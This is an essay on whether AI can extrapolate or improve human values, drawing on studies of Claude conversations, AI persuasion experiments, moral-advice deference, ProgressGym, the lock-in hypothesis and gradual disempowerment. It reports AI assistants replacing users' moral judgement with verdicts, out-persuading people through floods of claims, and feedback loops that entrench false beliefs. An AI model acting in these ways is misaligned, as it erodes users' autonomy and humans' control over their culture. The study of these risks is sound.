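In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, and found people asking for moral verdicts and getting them. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product, and it used its own models to classify the conversations.

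One model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Its ratings included "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that the AI's values will override a user's when she delegates moral judgements to it. In a mild case, she occasionally asks what the AI thinks but makes the decision herself. In a moderate case, she regularly treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong. In a severe case, she systematically hands over her moral judgement, for example by saying that she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance.

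The study also rated the potential for distorted beliefs about reality and for actions out of line with the user's values. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

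A rate of 1 in 2,100 is low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases among them. The rates also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

In a typical case involving values, a user asked whether she was in the wrong or whether her partner was manipulating her. Claude called the partner "toxic" or told her to leave, and she accepted this with little argument. Anthropic says Claude was not pushing users in a particular direction, because they asked for these verdicts and Claude gave them. An extrapolating agent might therefore be able to replace people's judgement with its own without manipulating them.

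These figures measure how often distortion could have occurred, because the researchers could not observe what users valued. The data could look the same for a woman who rightly left a cruel partner on Claude's advice and one who wrongly left a kind partner. The classifier is also imprecise. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, especially when mild cases are three times as common as moderate ones.

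Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. The last result is weak reassurance, because the method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed might see nothing to regret, just as a stable result passes Armstrong's local stopping rules.

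The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that a user had made a distorted value judgement or acted against her values, partly because the method counted expressions of regret as signs. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably.

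People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and they rated whole conversations without seeing what else Claude might have said. But developers who trained directly on these ratings would reward Claude for giving verdicts, at least until users acted on those verdicts and regretted it.

Developers usually train on something less direct, such as a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out answers that take over the user's judgement. For each prompt, the preference model chose among up to 32 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its choices neither raised nor lowered the share of such answers by much. This is more encouraging than the simulated therapy sessions, though choosing among 32 responses puts much less pressure on a model than repeated training does.

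### Debating champions, canvassers and a charity

Claude's users chose what to talk about, and nobody had told Claude to convince them of anything. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model does try to persuade people. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They preregistered the experiments, committing to their design and main analyses before collecting data.

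In the first three experiments, people in an online panel rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, without being told which it was, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings relative to the control group, and how much further the AI shifted them.

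| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual human did better than the AI's average.

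The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at noticing when a partner's claims were false.

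Ruth's AI might therefore be able to shake her faith with a flood of claims, without any special insight into her. The result also gives some support to restricting an AI to relaxed conversation, a remedy that Armstrong doubted. A limit on length and speed is easy to define, and it removed the AI's measured advantage over human experts. The AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater, however, and a more capable model might be more persuasive with the same number of words.

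In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes. They talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the AI by 21.3%, about three times as much.

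Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The follow-up was not preregistered.

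The participants were paid volunteers whose opinions about public policy moved a few points on a scale, a far smaller change than the ten-minute brainwashing in Armstrong's puzzle, which alters what someone lives for. In the re-surveyed group, about six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared by the follow-up. This fading matters for extrapolation because the result depends on when an agent records a person's values. An agent that asked someone what she valued immediately after talking to her could mistake a temporary effect of its own arguments for her considered view.

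A waiting period like Ruth's three months might therefore protect people better than it seemed. It is hard to say how much better, because nobody measured the effects between the conversation and the follow-up or tested whether repeated conversations sustain them. An agent could talk to Ruth again during the wait, and waiting does not help someone who has already donated or voted.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

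Hackenburg and colleagues studied policy and charity. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied everyday dilemmas in which a person can act in her own interest or for the sake of others. In their first study, participants read advice written by a language model, which some of them believed came from a human philosopher. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found the advice equally persuasive whichever source they believed it had.

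In the second study, people interacted with a real model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or irrelevant advice at first. The quality of this early advice made no difference to how far people followed the model's later advice on the dilemmas. In the third study, the model supported its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

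Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to such advice one answer at a time, as long as it seems good enough. That would weaken one of the tests applied to Ruth's AI, the test of whether a change of mind came from reasons. If the bare recommendation would have worked as well, good arguments in a transcript don't show that the arguments persuaded anyone. But a recommendation may instead prompt people to think of reasons for themselves, in which case they are still reasoning even if the model gives no arguments.

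Changing someone's answer about a dilemma may also be easier than changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred an AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when their choices had real payoffs. The Save the Children result differed, perhaps because that AI had instructions to win donations rather than give advice.

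### How to test an extrapolation directly

None of these studies compared a model's prediction of what a person would value after reflection with what that person came to value. The simulated users had no later values to check, and the Claude study did not observe its users' values. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants months later, but their AI had argued for a conclusion the researchers assigned and had not predicted what each person would later think.

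A direct test would be feasible. Suppose researchers recruit 600 people who are unsure whether it is wrong for them to eat meat. The participants fill in a questionnaire about their values and say which way they lean. A model then predicts what each person will think after three months of reflection. It sees only these answers and asks no questions, so it can't influence the participants. The researchers seal the predictions. The participants then spend three months reading both sides and talking to people they trust, without using AI, and give their verdicts at the end and again six months later.

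The researchers would show the prediction at the start to only a randomly chosen half of the participants. Suppose it is right for 65% of those who never saw it and 80% of those who did. With 300 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, so a gap of 15 would mean that seeing the prediction had helped make it come true.

The model's predictions also have to be more accurate than simple guesses. If 70% of the people who never saw a prediction ended up with the view they already leaned towards, predicting no change would have been right more often than the model was for that group. Someone who looked only at the other half, who saw the predictions and for whom the model was right 80% of the time, could easily conclude that it understood people well. It would also be useful to compare the model's predictions with a friend's.

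The same experiment could measure path dependence by randomly varying whether people read the case for eating meat first or the case against it. If 60% of one group and 35% of the other concluded that eating meat was wrong, at least 25% of people would have reached a different conclusion had they read the arguments in the other order. Like Giovanni, these people would have no single answer to find, and an agent that confidently reported one would be wrong about them even if its prediction came true.

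Testing for steering would require additional groups who reflect with the model's help. One group would use a version of the model that earns the same reward whatever they conclude, and another would use a version that earns more if they decide that eating meat is fine. If the second group reached that conclusion more often, the model's reward would have influenced their values. The researchers should also record how the model influenced them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which ran experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries, measures separately how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much it changes what people believe and do. Participants would have to agree in advance to use a model that might be biased, which could make them wary and make the effect look smaller.

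Success would show that a model can predict three months of one person's reflection on a familiar question, but not that her later view was better than her earlier one. The test is also limited to answers that a person can soon judge for herself. Fred the hunter-gatherer could not check a prediction about AI design for years, and if the AI acted on the prediction before then, its actions would shape Fred before he could check it.

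## Slow moral change and the proposal for a long reflection

A model that passed the three-month test might still fail on values that take years to form. Some philosophers think people can acquire certain values only by living through the changes that produce them. If so, an extrapolating agent could go wrong even if it had no stake in the answer. But the philosophers' claim could mean that nobody can predict such values, that predictions will often be wrong, or only that acting on a correct prediction would take away something people want.

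Becoming a parent is the standard example. Suppose Nora has no children and can't decide whether she wants any. An agent extrapolating her values has to work out what she would want if she knew more, which might include knowing what it is like to be a mother.

### An experience Nora has not had

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that Nora cannot make this decision rationally by imagining life with a child. A rational choice needs at least a rough value for each outcome, and Paul thinks Nora can't get one. She compares people like Nora to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she sees red, she doesn't know what seeing it is like, so she can't tell whether it will delight or terrify her.

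Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a first child is usually both.

Being cautious doesn't solve the problem. A diner can avoid the worst outcome by ordering steak instead of unfamiliar seafood because she has eaten good and bad versions of similar dishes, but someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't say how bad the worst case would be. Nora could rely on statistics instead. Paul cites surveys in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average, though she admits the evidence is mixed. But if women had to follow that average, a woman who had always longed for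 a child would have to stay childless.

Paul concedes that the obstacle is practical. If a perfect physical duplicate of Nora had a child and told Nora how good it was, she could use that report in her decision, even without knowing what the experience was like. Paul sets this case aside as science fiction, which is reasonable in a paper about ordinary couples, but a sufficiently detailed simulation of Nora would be such a duplicate.

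So extrapolation is still possible under Paul's argument, but there is good reason to expect errors from any agent whose model of Nora is less than a duplicate, since nothing she has said or done so far resembles the experience in question. A reader of Armstrong's 2013 post made a similar point about values in general, arguing that people base many of their values on experience and that there is a limit to how far anyone can extrapolate from experience they haven't had. The reader compared this to business plans, which are of limited use because companies discover new opportunities through the work itself.

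Even a perfect duplicate would not settle which life is better for Nora. Suppose a duplicate with a child rates her life at 8 out of 10, while a childless duplicate rates hers at 7. Judged by what Nora cares about now, such as travel and quiet evenings, the mother's life might score only 4. Paul notes that having a child may change a parent's preferences so that an outcome she would once have rated badly becomes a good one. The agent then has to choose between Nora's current standards and those she would have as a mother, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

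1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives two replies to Paul. One is that Nora can authentically choose by values she doesn't endorse yet but will later. The other is that some of what makes parenthood meaningful is objective, and she can understand it beforehand. She can see the point of raising someone who depends on her, for example. But Paul thinks that what parenthood feels like could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else, and Nora can't tell whether it will from the part she understands.

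### Growing into a value

For most people, deciding to become a parent is one step in a longer change. In *Aspiration*, a review of the philosopher Agnes Callard's book of the same name, Thomason explains that would-be parents spend time imagining parenthood, reading about it and watching other people's children. Callard calls this kind of gradual change aspiration. In a passage quoted by Katsafanas (2019) in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, she defines it as a rational process by which people "work to care about" something new.

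It is puzzling that anyone would do this work for something she doesn't yet care about. Callard's example is a student in a music class who promises herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony. She needs the chocolate because she doesn't yet love music, but she would refuse any route to a good grade that didn't help her to appreciate it. Callard says that she acts on a "proleptic" reason, which has one side that appeals to her as she is and another that reflects the person she is trying to become. Nora might look after her niece on Saturdays for a reason like this, partly to help her sister and partly in the hope of becoming someone who enjoys it.

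Katsafanas doubts that we need a special kind of reason to explain such cases. He once hated running but liked being outdoors and clearing his head, so he kept at it until he loved running itself. Running became easier, and he began to notice pleasures he had missed, such as control over his fatigue. He had ordinary reasons at every stage, and he gained more of them as he went on. He adds that people seldom understand their goals completely, whether or not they are trying to change.

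Katsafanas seems right about the reasons, but his account doesn't make an extrapolating agent's task any easier. His later reasons for running came from running. To predict Nora's later reasons, the agent would have to foresee both what she would notice over a hundred Saturdays and how she would reason about it. This makes the prediction less reliable, though not impossible.

Suppose the agent correctly foresees that in two years Nora will love looking after children, and it has a drug that would make her love it tonight. The music student would refuse a grade that came without an appreciation of music, but that doesn't mean she would refuse the appreciation if it came without the work. Many people would happily take a pill that made them like vegetables.

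But the drug might not produce the same value. *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on how minds come to have values, describes a friendship as made up of habits, memories and skills that support each other. Someone who lost all of these might still feel warmth on seeing her friend, but the warmth would probably fade. If Nora's love of children is like this, the drug would give her a feeling without the habits that sustain it. An agent could try to supply the habits and memories too, but the memories would be false. The case against installing values directly is therefore strongest for values that consist partly of a shared history, and weak for ones like a taste in vegetables.

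### A decision that two people want to make themselves

Nora and her partner, Sam, want to decide together whether to have a child. An agent predicts that they will say yes after a year of talking. Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't replace their decision, and they would have good reason to object if the agent started arranging a pregnancy.

*Ah Motiva 2* calls a commitment like theirs a process value, because it concerns how to settle a question rather than what the answer should be. In the essay's example, people who value parliamentary government need not agree on a budget, only that parliament should set it. Someone could work out a ranking of outcomes from parliament's decisions afterwards, but doing so in advance might require simulating the whole debate, in which case the agent would only have moved the argument to a group of simulated copies.

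This point comes closest to showing that extrapolation cannot work. The agent may be able to predict what Nora and Sam will choose, but it can't fulfil their wish to choose by choosing for them, just as nobody can fulfil a runner's wish to complete a marathon by driving her to the finish. This applies only to decisions that people want to make themselves, and Nora and Sam don't want to spend a year debating whether their tap water is safe, for example.

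People may also need to argue to find the right answer. In *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (2018), an interview for the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Callard says that Socrates divided inquiry into two jobs, with one person making claims and another trying to refute them. She thinks this helps because inquirers want both to believe truths and to avoid falsehoods, and these aims conflict, since a person could avoid all falsehoods by believing nothing. This is a good reason to include argument in an extrapolation, but an agent could argue with a copy of itself. Real people are required only if we add the wish to decide for oneself.

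### Safety first, then a long debate

The philosopher Toby Ord applies this wish to the whole of humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), he proposes that humanity should first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It should then hold a long reflection, perhaps lasting centuries, on what kind of future would be best. It should wait until after that reflection to take steps it can't undo, such as remaking human nature or committing distant galaxies to one purpose. MacAskill supports a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future*.

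Ord puts safety first because humanity might not survive long enough in a dangerous world to finish the debate. He estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have a (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, chance of surviving ten centuries of reflection. At a risk of one in a thousand per century, the chance would be 99%.

A long reflection requires more than survival, since a dictator or a single ideology could also end the debate. MacAskill points out that, paradoxically, a society may have to lock in some institutions, such as protection for free speech, to keep its options open, and those institutions will favour some outcomes over others.

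Anyone could take part in Ord's long reflection, but he expects many people to have only a passing interest. The debate might take place mainly among intellectuals or more widely in public life. He warns that everyone alive would still be a tiny minority of the people affected, most of whom are not yet born. This leaves open who may declare the debate over, and whoever can do so would hold the most powerful position in the scheme.

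A long reflection differs from CEV mainly in that real people do the reflecting, in real time. No agent has to guess the result, so an agent has fewer chances to steer it. But humanity would get only one attempt. Nora and Sam will never know what they would have decided if they had talked to her sister before they talked to his. A long reflection could depend just as much on the order in which people heard the arguments, and nobody could rerun it to find out.

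### Whether the debate would end in agreement

MacAskill has since co-written *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It concludes that, even in reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. Reasonably good conditions here are ones in which nothing prevents these people from bringing about a very good future if they want one.

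People agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and people may disagree much more about what to do once they have plenty of all three. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. The essay compares them to walkers who are still close together because they have gone only 10 metres from the same spot. Two walkers whose headings differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but almost three kilometres apart after 100 miles.

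Better advice might not bring people back into agreement. With advanced AI, each person could run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, but this would help only if people cared about the results. In an example from Forethought, someone is choosing a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, he might conclude that the money should go to strangers, but few people would cancel the present because of this. If there are moral truths, they may seem so alien that people learn them without wanting to act on them, or avoid learning them. If there are none, even two convinced utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are worth producing.

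These arguments are plausible, but nobody has seen reflection on this scale. The essay also sets a very high standard. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so a small disagreement can mean a huge loss. Someone who would be satisfied with a world free of poverty and war has less reason to worry if moral views fail to converge.

Forethought thinks partial agreement combined with trade is more promising. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar civilisation, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. After working through arguments like these, he now puts it at 5 to 10%.

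Trade would still need protection from threats, and it would fail if one group locked in its values early or if merely considering some idea was enough to convert people to it. It also works better for things that can be divided, such as galaxies, than for things that can't. If Nora wants a child and Sam doesn't, they can't divide the outcome between them.

### What waiting costs and whom it protects

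People and animals continue to suffer and die while a society debates moral questions. According to Forethought, humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, so more than seven trillion would be killed during a century spent deciding whether this is wrong. Ord's proposal doesn't require the slaughter to continue during the reflection, because closing a farm is reversible and a society can do it while the larger questions stay open. But waiting can also have irreversible effects. For example, a woman who reflects until she is 60 on whether to have a child will no longer be able to give birth to one.

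Competition is a harder problem. A country that postpones powerful technology for a century may fall behind one that doesn't, and might then have no say in what happens next. To prevent this, some authority would need the power to stop everyone from taking irreversible steps. It could use the same power to impose its own values or to prolong the debate indefinitely. Treaties banning a few specific acts would be less dangerous than a world government, but easier to break. I would not call a long reflection safe until someone has a credible answer to this problem.

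Slow moral change does not always result from reflection. Forethought suggests that modern values might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. People who grew up with the values that prevailed will naturally regard the change as progress. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after the church's president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Someone looking only at their present views could easily mistake the effect of that pressure for the result of a long internal debate.

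Waiting also protects values that deserve to be lost. Groups that suffered discrimination won rights partly by organising and protesting, which chickens can't do. Future digital minds might not protest either, if their designers made them enjoy servitude. A patient debate among people who benefit from a practice could leave it in place for a very long time.

The example of children who would veto growing up seems to show that present values should not be decisive. One reader of Armstrong's post disputed the example. He argued that adults worry about bills mainly so that they can live as well as they did as children, and that biology and social expectations explain the change in preferences better than greater intelligence does. Armstrong replied to the original comment that his institute had considered "superbabies", beings with adult intelligence and children's preferences, and whether allowing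 them would be moral or even required.

"You'll understand when you're older" is a poor argument for changing what a child cares about. But a child who could stop her own growth would probably also stop most of the experiences that might change her mind, and she would make the same choice again every year. Another reader suggested a compromise in which an AI would act on values only two or three steps beyond those a person holds now. The person could later raise or lower that limit if the extrapolated values supported the change. A racist could then move away from his racism gradually, without first approving of everything that would follow. This is sensible, although someone would have to decide what counts as a step.

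### A culture that no longer depends on people

Human values would keep changing while extrapolation was postponed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their culture gradually, without any AI seizing power. It treats ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now, these have needed people to carry them, which has limited the harm they could do. Communities ruined by an idea tended to fail, and the idea usually disappeared with them. The Shakers, for example, a Christian group that required celibacy, have dwindled to a handful of members.

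AI could remove this limit by creating ideas, passing them on and choosing which ones people see. An idea might then spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, even if it harms the people who hold it. Nora might get most of her news, advice and affection from AI companions. Her generation could lose interest in having children without anyone intending it. The ideas behind this change would survive even if the population died out.

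Kulveit and colleagues give the Sydney persona as an early example. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models learned from the text. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, can now take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The harm has been small, and one persona is weak evidence that AI will come to dominate culture. The old limit was also a poor safeguard. Slavery lasted for thousands of years under it, because a practice can be terrible for many people without destroying the society that keeps it.

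The argument about speed is stronger. Societies took decades to learn to deal with spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. AI could produce new versions of these faster than people learn to resist them. Avoiding AI may not be realistic either, because people who avoid it will find it harder to take part in a culture that relies on it.

A long reflection would therefore require people to avoid war and dictatorship and to remain able to direct the culture in which they debate. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preserving that ability. Restricting AI's role in culture might help, but whoever wrote the restrictions would also influence the debate.

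### Speed, pressure and reversibility

The case for slow reflection combines the concerns that values might change too fast, under pressure, or in a way that nobody can undo. These problems often occur together, but they can also occur separately.

The speed of a change in values matters least by itself. Paul notes that fathers often say they changed when they first saw or held their newborn, and hardly anyone distrusts their love because it came so quickly. If Nora's relatives reproached her for twenty years until she gave in, her change would be slow and much more worrying.

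Whether Nora was pressured is a better guide to whether a value is really her own, but everyone grows up under some pressure. Pressure also sometimes does a great deal of good. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to, and waiting until every slave-owner had freely changed his mind would have been far worse. Banning improper pressure would also require a definition of manipulation, which Byrnes could not find.

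Reversibility is the most important part of the argument because it is useful even when nobody can tell whether a change is good. The damage from a hasty or pressured change is limited if people can discover and correct the mistake, but without that ability even a slow, careful change can do permanent damage. This is why Ord wants humanity to delay irreversible steps rather than all change. An agent that expected Nora to want a child could help her find a flat with a spare room, which she could use as a study if the agent was wrong, but it should leave the decision about pregnancy to her and Sam.

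People rarely want to return to values they no longer hold, as with Ruth and her church. Once Nora has a child, she can't undo it and probably won't want to. A society can return to old values more easily, because its members change at different times and dissenters can keep an old value alive. Some of those dissenters will be racists, so the society has to let people keep bad opinions while preventing them from acting on the worst ones.

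Speed and pressure matter mainly when they remove these dissenters. If everyone consults the same extrapolating agent and adopts its conclusions in the same week, nobody will remember the old values well enough to defend them. People will then have lost their best chance of finding out whether the new values are better.

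## Three attempts to aim AI at improved values

A language model trained on today's opinions can pass on today's moral mistakes, just as a machine built by the ancient Greeks would have passed on theirs. It can also make the people who consult it more confident in their mistaken views. Three proposals published since 2024 aim for something better than current values. The first is to forecast future values from past ones, the second is to ask people which values they find wiser, and the third is to set standards that no human wish may override, even a carefully extrapolated one.

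### Forecasting values from nine centuries of text

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, want AI to learn how morals have improved over time, so that it can anticipate further improvements instead of reinforcing today's blind spots. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, laws and letters, and sorted it by century. They then further trained two sizes of the language model Llama 3 on each century's texts, producing 18 models to represent people from the thirteenth to twenty-first centuries. When someone asks how God and the king are related, the larger thirteenth-century model answers that God has authority over everyone, including the king, while the larger twenty-first-century model answers that it depends on the culture.

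To measure a model's values, the researchers ask it thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, priorities and world views, and condense the answers into 19 numbers. They compare two models by treating each list as a vector and measuring the angle between the two, with a score of 1 if the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

The framework sets three tasks, each with steps of one century. In PG-Follow, an AI sees each century's preferences in turn and has to match them. In PG-Predict, it sees the same preferences but gets more credit for matching later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the AI also influences a simulated human. At each step, the researchers train the simulated human on answers from the next century's model and then on the AI's answers, and score how close its values have come to those of later centuries.

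The simplest methods, which Qiu and colleagues call lifelong, retrain the AI on each century's preferences. Extrapolative methods predict what people will prefer in a later century and then train the AI on that prediction.

The choice of formula matters a great deal. Suppose that the models of three successive centuries score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on the view that parents should not hit their children. (These scores are invented.) A straight line through the last two predicts

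0.6 + (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.7,

while a quadratic curve through all three predicts

3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5.

The line continues the latest rise at the same rate. The quadratic also continues the slowdown, from a rise of 0.3 to one of 0.1, so it predicts a fall of 0.1 next. The gap between the two forecasts grows with every century.

| Forecast | Next century | Second century | Third century |
|---|---|---|---|
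| No change | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Straight line | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Quadratic | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

All three forecasts fit the same history. A designer who expects moral progress to continue will prefer the straight-line forecast, but the forecast was supposed to test that expectation.

ProgressGym's own methods extrapolate choices between two answers, coded +1 and −1, and this can reverse or exaggerate a change in opinion. Suppose one century's model prefers an answer that defends beating children (−1), and the next two centuries' models prefer an answer that condemns it (+1 each). Linear extrapolation predicts +1 for the following century. Quadratic extrapolation predicts 3 − 3 − 1 = −1, so an AI trained on that prediction would learn to defend beating children again, even though opinion had turned against it and stayed there. If opinion had changed only in the latest of the three centuries,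 the linear prediction would be +3 and the quadratic +5. ProgressGym treats these numbers as strengths of preference and repeats the pair of answers in the training data up to five times, so a single recent change can get five times the usual weight.

Qiu and colleagues tested the methods on the smaller models, using two standard ways of training on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the preferences directly. The table gives the better score where they tried two variants of a method. (The paper's definition of "first-order" and "second-order" extrapolation differs by one degree from its theorem about them, so neither label should be matched to the line or the quadratic above.)

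| Method | Follow (out of 8) | Predict (out of 45) | Coevolve (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, RLHF | 4.3 | 23.3 | 38.6 |
| Lifelong, DPO | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| First-order, RLHF | 6.2 | 27.2 | failed |
| First-order, DPO | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Second-order, RLHF | 6.8 | 29.5 | failed |
| Second-order, DPO | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

A method that makes no predictions got the best score for prediction. Second-order extrapolation came first on PG-Coevolve, but by only 0.3 points out of 45, and with RLHF both extrapolative methods damaged the model so badly that it stopped following instructions. The researchers describe these results as exploratory. They are a reason to doubt that simple extrapolation improves on keeping up with current values, but they are weak evidence either way, because the models of different centuries gave nearly the same answers to basic moral questions. All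 of them started as modern Llama models, and training on old books may not have displaced what those had already learned.

The texts are also almost entirely English, and the mix of sources changes from century to century, so a shift from sermons to law reports could look like a shift in values. More fundamentally, a formula can strengthen or weaken an existing attitude but can't produce a new moral concept. Qiu and colleagues suspect that new concepts have driven much of historical progress, and suggest that AI might help by doing moral philosophy.

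"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" says it makes no assumption about the direction of moral progress. Yet its PG-Predict test would give full marks to an AI that held twenty-first-century values in the thirteenth century, so the score treats whatever came later as an improvement. Many people will accept that for the abolition of slavery, but it is harder to accept as a general rule, since values sometimes prevail because their holders won a war.

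This approach extrapolates values with a formula, and the people who choose the formula have most of the influence over the result. Anyone can check a forecast about a past century against what happened next. But a forecast about the twenty-second century has the same problem as a prediction about Fred the hunter-gatherer, because an AI acting on it would influence people's values before anyone could check it. Engineers could quickly retrain the AI if the forecast looked wrong, but that would not reverse the AI's effect on the people who had used it.

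### A model that learns from the people it teaches

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study this effect in language models that learn from their own users. A model picks up people's opinions from what they write, repeats those opinions to them with some authority, and then learns from what they write next. The paper's hypothesis is that this loop will eventually lock in false beliefs, meaning that people can no longer revise their views in practice.

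The argument starts from a simple model in which 100 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own imperfect measurements and also consults a language model, which bases its estimate on what the people report. She treats that estimate as independent evidence, but it partly reflects her own earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice.

Let λ₁ be the weight the language model gives to each person's report, λ₂ the weight each person gives to the language model, and N − 1 the number of people. The group is certain never to settle on the truth if

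(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

If both weights are 0.1, the product for 100 people is exactly 1, so the confidence people put into the loop returns to them at full strength, although they have learned nothing new. If λ₁ rises to 0.2, the product is 2, and the influence of old opinions doubles with each pass through the loop. New measurements add only a fixed amount each time, so they can't keep up, and people's early errors become permanent. In 15 simulations with a product of 1.1, every group settled on a false answer.

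This threshold looks very easy to cross if the language model adds up people's reports, because the number of users multiplies the other two terms and popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. If the model averaged the reports instead, each would get a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the model more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

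How the result applies to values is also less clear, because values may have no true answer for the group to miss. The nearest equivalent of a measurement might be experience, such as a parent seeing how a child reacts to being hit. The loop could drown out such experience just as it drowns out measurements.

A second experiment used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people discussing contentious topics from the Reddit forum *Change My View*. In each round they consulted an "expert", played by the same model, which based its opinion on theirs. On all four topics the group converged near one extreme. One group that started evenly split over whether Justice Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring finished at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows how deference can turn a divided group into a uniform one, but the same model played everyone, which would make agreement more likely, and the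 group received no new evidence from outside.

For evidence about real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 users had with OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

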